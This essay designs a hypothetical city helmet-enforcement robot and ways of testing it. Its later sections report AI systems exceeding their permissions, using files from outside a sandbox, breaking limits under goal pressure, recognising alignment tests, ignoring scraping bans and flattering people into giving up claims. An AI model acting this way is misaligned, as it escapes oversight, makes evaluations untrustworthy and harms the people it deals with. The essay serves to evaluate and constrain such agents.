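A city that lets residents help set the rules for its cameras could also ask them how an AI agent that talks to people should behave. The findings on officers, cameras and chatbots suggest that the agent should identify itself, give its reasons, listen, treat similar cases the same way, be courteous, stay within its powers, refuse unlawful orders and keep records. A city can test for all of these behaviours, but current AI models still sometimes exceed their instructions and often notice when someone is testing them, so for now they are better suited to giving warnings than to penalising people.

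### A cyclist without a helmet

Suppose a city fines cyclists who ride without a helmet, but exempts anyone whose doctor has certified that they can't wear one. A rider who left the certificate at home has seven days to send it in.

The city puts a robot at a busy junction. It can speak, take pictures, ask for a rider's name and send a report to an official, who decides whether to issue a fine. The robot can't fine or detain anyone, so it has only a little more power than Hangzhou's robots, which can only give warnings.

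A woman rides up without a helmet. The robot asks her to stop, and she says she has a medical exemption.

### Who is asking?

An enforcement robot should begin by telling the person it approaches that it is an AI and which authority it works for. It could say, "Hello. I'm an automated system working for the city police, number 14." The person needs this information to complain to the right people, and could use the number to check on the police website that the robot is genuine.

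People can't be relied on to tell whether an enforcement agent is a machine or whose authority it has. In the British chat experiment, some people took the human operator for a machine, and a robot with a natural voice could cause the opposite mistake. A shopping centre could also get more obedience than it is entitled to by putting a police-style cap on its own robot.

A cyclist in traffic may not hear what the robot says, so interviewing riders a few metres down the road is a better test than checking the script. The riders should be able to say whether they spoke to a person or a machine, whom it worked for, and whether they had to stay.

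### The rule and the evidence

Next, the robot should name the exact rule and show her its evidence, a picture of her without a helmet. Even empty reasons raised fairness ratings in the German experiment, so the city can't use ratings alone to judge whether the robot gives adequate explanations.

Testers should compare every rule the robot cites with the text of the law, and fail the robot if it cites a rule that doesn't exist, however convincing it sounds. They should also show it riders it can't see clearly, such as someone with a hood over a helmet, and check that it says it is unsure.

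### A hearing that can change the result

The robot should ask for her side before it reports her, and her answer should be able to change what happens. If she shows a valid certificate, the robot should thank her and send no report. If the certificate is at home, the robot should explain how to send it in. It doesn't need to know her diagnosis, and it shouldn't discuss her health over a loudspeaker.

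This would give her more of a voice than drivers had in the Brisbane breath-test trial. The robot could still fail by listening politely and then sending the same report whatever she tells it. Testers can check for this by repeating the encounter and changing only one relevant fact, such as whether the certificate is valid, out of date or left at home. The robot's response should change each time.

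### When eloquent people talk their way out

Voice can conflict with neutrality, because some people are much better than others at explaining themselves. The table shows how two robots might treat four cyclists. One judges how convincing each cyclist's story is, while the other checks only the facts that matter under the law.

| Certificate | What the cyclist says | Robot that judges the story | Robot that checks the facts |
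|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with her | A fluent account of her condition and the law | Lets her go | Lets her go |
| Valid, at home | "Can't wear one. Hurts." | Reports her | Gives her seven days to send it |
| None | A long, moving story | Lets her go | Reports her |
| None | "I forgot." | Reports her | Reports her |

The first robot gives both eloquent cyclists what they want, although only one is exempt. Human officers can make this mistake too, but different officers are persuaded by different things. If every robot runs the same model, a story that persuades the robot at one junction will probably persuade the robots at all of them, and cyclists can share it online.

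One remedy is to split the job between two parts of the system. The first asks every rider the same questions and records on a short form whether she wore a helmet, claims an exemption, and has a valid certificate. The second decides from the form without seeing the conversation. The rider still gets a hearing, but charm has less influence on the result.

Testers should then try to talk the robot out of following its rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark, or standard test, that puts AI agents under this kind of pressure. It checks whether they follow the rules throughout a task, because an agent can break a rule along the way and still produce an acceptable result.

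The form wouldn't remove every advantage. An articulate cyclist may know about the exemption and mention it straight away, while someone else with the same condition just apologises, so the robot has to tell everyone about the exemption. Some people will then claim it falsely, but the certificate requirement should catch most of them.

Excuses that nobody foresaw are harder to handle. For example, a cyclist might have just lent her helmet to an injured child. The form needs a space for other reasons, which the robot passes to the official without judging them, so that a person keeps some discretion. This wouldn't satisfy the British drivers who wanted an officer to take their skill into account, but the helmet law makes no exception for skilled cyclists either.

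### A test with matched pairs

Treating like cases alike means that legally irrelevant details, such as a rider's accent, race or clothes, don't affect the result. AI systems can pick up such biases without anyone intending it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give the example of a system that learns that men commit more violent crime and then refuses a man something it would do for a woman.

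A matched-pair test can find this. Testers prepare two versions of an encounter that differ in only one irrelevant detail, for instance by having actors record the same answers in two accents. Suppose they run 1,000 pairs with these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Robot treats both riders the same | 940 |
| Robot reports only the rider with a foreign accent | 42 |
| Robot reports only the rider with a local accent | 18 |

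If accent made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. The robot therefore seems biased, and it reports about 24 more riders per 1,000 when they have a foreign accent.

Even a 30–30 split would be a problem, because the same facts would lead to different results in 6 percent of pairs. Testers should also run each recording twice to see how often the result changes.

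The test should cover the robot's manner as well as its decisions, such as how often it asks for proof. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati et al., 2026) found that people rated Los Angeles officers 0.34 points less respectful on a five-point scale when the driver had a foreign accent. Ratings were higher when the driver was a woman or had a middle-class rather than a working-class car. Real stops differ in many ways, so these gaps may not all be due to bias. Testers can avoid this problem with a robot by keeping everything else the same.

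### Who decides what counts as courtesy?

The researchers in the Los Angeles study mainly wanted to find out how much people disagree about respect. They sampled about 1,000 traffic stops filmed by body cameras, and 27 people rated how respectful the officer and driver were in some of them. Five raters had worked in law enforcement, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither background.

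The raters with police experience scored officers 0.53 points higher than the 20 did. Surprisingly, the two raters with a history of arrest or prison also scored them higher, by 0.55 points, but two people can't represent everyone who has been arrested. The raters' age, race and gender made no significant difference, although 27 raters are too few to rule one out. The study is therefore better evidence that people judge the same stop differently than that particular groups are harsher.

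Golazizian and colleagues also trained a language model to predict each person's rating from a transcript. Its predictions of how police-affiliated raters scored officers were off by about 0.7 points on average, which would be a problem for a city that might want to grade its robots with such a model. The error was about 0.35 for the two raters with a history of arrest or prison, perhaps because the model had only two people's habits to learn. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, which matters if a robot speaks aloud.

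It is easier to agree on whether the robot did certain things. The researchers' checklist for officers includes:

- greeting the person and introducing themselves
- explaining the reason for the stop and asking for the person's side
- explaining what happens next and checking that the person understands
- telling the person when they are free to leave
- not interrupting or dragging out the stop

It is especially important for a robot to tell people they can leave, since some people obey robots because they don't know what else to do. A panel of residents could judge whatever the checklist doesn't cover. The city should publish the ratings separately for each group, because a good average could hide that one group finds the robot rude.

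The checklist also gives credit for warmth, so it might reward flattery. A robot that tells the cyclist she is "obviously a responsible rider" could be flattering her into accepting a fine, and telling her that "most people just pay" presses her to give up. To test for this, researchers could run a role-play in which volunteers have a valid exemption and earn more if they avoid the fine. If more of them drop their claim after talking to the robot than after reading a plain notice, the robot is too persuasive.

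### What if she rides away?

A robot should use only the powers that the law and its operators have given it, and hand over to a person any case that needs more. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari suggest in *Regulating Police Robots* that laws on officers' conduct could extend to robots. Those laws set a sensible upper limit, but a robot should usually have fewer powers than an officer because it is worse at judging unusual situations.

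If the cyclist rides off, the robot shouldn't chase her or block her path. Doing so would risk a crash, and she might be legally entitled to hit the robot. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, explain that American law generally lets people use proportionate force if they reasonably believe someone or something is about to hurt them, even if they are wrong. A robot is property and has no right to defend itself, so a fairly minor threat could justify destroying it. They give the example of a robot that quietly follows someone home at night, at a distance its designers consider safe.

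If the robot lets the cyclist go, it may never learn who she was, because bicycles usually have no number plates. The city might then be tempted to add facial recognition. That would turn a helmet check into a way of identifying everyone who passes, so it should require a separate public decision.

Performance targets are another reason a robot might exceed its powers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 scenarios to test whether agents break legal, ethical or safety limits when they have strong incentives to meet a goal. A city could run a similar test by giving the robot a daily quota of reports and checking whether it starts reporting people in hats as bareheaded. The city should never use such a quota on the street.

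The robot should hand the case to a human officer when a rider asks for a person, seems ill or is a child alone, or when the facts are unclear. Testers can act out these situations and time how long it takes to reach someone who can change the result. The city also has to pay for enough staff. If its robots gave 1,500 warnings a day and 5 percent of those riders asked for a person, staff would answer 75 calls. At five minutes each, the calls would take just over six hours, so one officer might manage them if they didn't all come during rush hour.

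### Refusing unlawful orders

Suppose the mayor's office tells the robots to ignore valid exemption certificates, or to report helmetless cyclists only when they are leaving an opposition rally. A human officer might refuse, and *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent should too.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast two kinds of AI agent, both loyal to the person they work for. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that helps its boss and it can probably get away with it. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist on perfect obedience to every minor rule. They care most about basic criminal, constitutional and tort law, and think the case for law-following AI is strongest when an agent exercises government power.

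Legal penalties don't deter an AI enforcement agent. Suppose a prison warden withholds a prisoner's medicine as a punishment and permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but not an AI warden, because an AI isn't legally a person. The state itself may also be immune.

Another reason is that rulers need people to carry out their orders. Some soldiers, police and officials may refuse to help an elected leader become a dictator. Replacing them with obedient AI systems would remove this obstacle.

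Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, though. Officials kept Robodebt going despite the legal warnings, and most of Milgram's participants obeyed. Still, a ruler can't know in advance which officers will refuse, and even a few can delay an order or expose it. A thousand robots running the same model would probably all refuse or all obey. They could restrain a ruler better than human officers do if the model reliably refuses unlawful orders, but if it doesn't, no human officers would be left to object.

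The proposal has a legal gap. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law currently imposes duties only on persons, so there are no laws for an AI to follow. He and his colleagues propose that legislators give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights.

A more serious objection is that a ruler who controls the legislature can make a cruel order lawful. A human officer could still refuse it, but an agent that only followed the law would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues defend using the law to limit AI agents partly because elected representatives make it, so their argument is weakest where democracy is failing. They don't rule out moral reasoning by AI agents as an extra safeguard.

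It can also be unclear whether an order is lawful. One question in the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues is whether an agent should follow a law's literal wording or its purpose. A robot enforcing helmet rules can avoid most of this difficulty by putting a doubtful order on hold and asking a lawyer, because waiting a day does no serious harm. A robot dealing with an armed standoff wouldn't have time to do this.

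The simplest test is to give the system unlawful orders and count how often it refuses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a study by Mavi and colleagues that did this with unlawful military targeting orders. A system could pass this test by refusing nearly everything, so Hernandez Delgado proposes in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that testers also measure how often it refuses lawful requests. For the helmet robots, testers could pair "check every cyclist at this junction" with "check every cyclist who looks foreign".

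Tests of enforcement agents should include unlawful orders split into steps that each look harmless. For example, one official might ask for the route of the opposition rally, and another might move the robots there and turn them off everywhere else. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law when given harmless requests, doesn't yet cover multi-step tasks and recommends adding them.

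### When a developer sets the limits

If a robot can refuse orders, the company that trained it may end up deciding what an elected government can do. This worry is central to a legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and in March the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department then cancelled Anthropic's contracts and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

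The courts have disagreed so far. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation, calling the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a different law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

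Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company supplying essential AI while keeping control over lawful military uses of it. Voters can remove a government whose surveillance they dislike, but not Anthropic's managers.

But requiring a company to allow every lawful use leaves the government to judge what is lawful. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges also worried at a hearing in May that the model itself might behave unpredictably. Removing the limits from a contract wouldn't prevent that.

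Law-following AI is a partial compromise because its limits come from legislation, not from the developer's values. It would carry out lawful surveillance even if its developer disapproved, but would refuse illegal surveillance. This is close to what the Pentagon asked for, except that the model would also check whether an order was lawful. A company that thinks the law permits too much wouldn't be satisfied, but it could choose not to sell to the government.

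A city could put the limits on its police robots in a public ordinance and repeat them in the vendor's contract. The vendor shouldn't be able to change these limits with a software update. To check this, the city could give the robots the same lawful and unlawful orders before and after each update and compare the responses.

### A record that outsiders can check

The robot should keep a record of each encounter that leads to a report. The cyclist needs this record to appeal, and auditors need it to find mistakes. The record should contain the picture, the rule, the completed form, the software version and the steps from the facts to the result.

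A language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. Testers can check for this by replaying the encounter with the recorded reason removed. If the recorded reason for reporting the cyclist is that her certificate was out of date, the robot shouldn't report her when the certificate is valid. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should also be able to reach the same result from the record.

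Hernandez Delgado recommends keeping a log of refusals for auditors. The log should also include orders the robots obeyed, since an unlawful order does more harm when they obey it. It should go to someone outside the chain of command, because the mayor's office is unlikely to report its own unlawful order.

Records can also become a form of surveillance. The city should promptly delete pictures of riders who got only a warning, and shouldn't keep medical certificates after someone has checked them.

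### How reliable are current models?

AI agents don't reliably follow rules unless someone tells them to. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents obey websites' bans on scraping (automatically copying their content). When the instructions didn't push them either way, the agents complied less than 5 percent of the time. The makers of a police robot would presumably tell it which laws to follow, so it should comply far more often. But the result supports O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that AI agents won't necessarily obey the law by default.

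Models have improved at staying within their limits, though not steadily. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for these tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

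These tests may also make models look safer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't prove the suspicion improved its behavior, but nobody can assume it would behave the same way in real enforcement work.

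Even without this problem, a city would need many tests. If a robot passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 1,500 encounters a day, that could mean 15 failures daily. To show that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

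Some of the tests should therefore take place on the street, with actors the robot can't easily tell apart from ordinary cyclists. Staff should also check a random sample of real encounters, including ones where the robot let the rider go. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should have proof that agents will obey the law before giving them power. Unannounced tests can provide some of this proof, but to run most of them, a city must first start a trial where the robot's mistakes do little harm.

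Limits built into the surrounding software and hardware are more dependable than the model's good behaviour. If the software that issues fines accepts instructions only from an official's account, a robot can't fine a cyclist even if someone persuades it to try. The robot can also be built with a low top speed and no facial recognition. With such limits, a current model could reasonably remind cyclists about helmets and collect their explanations. There isn't yet good evidence that a current model could safely decide penalties on its own or physically stop anyone.
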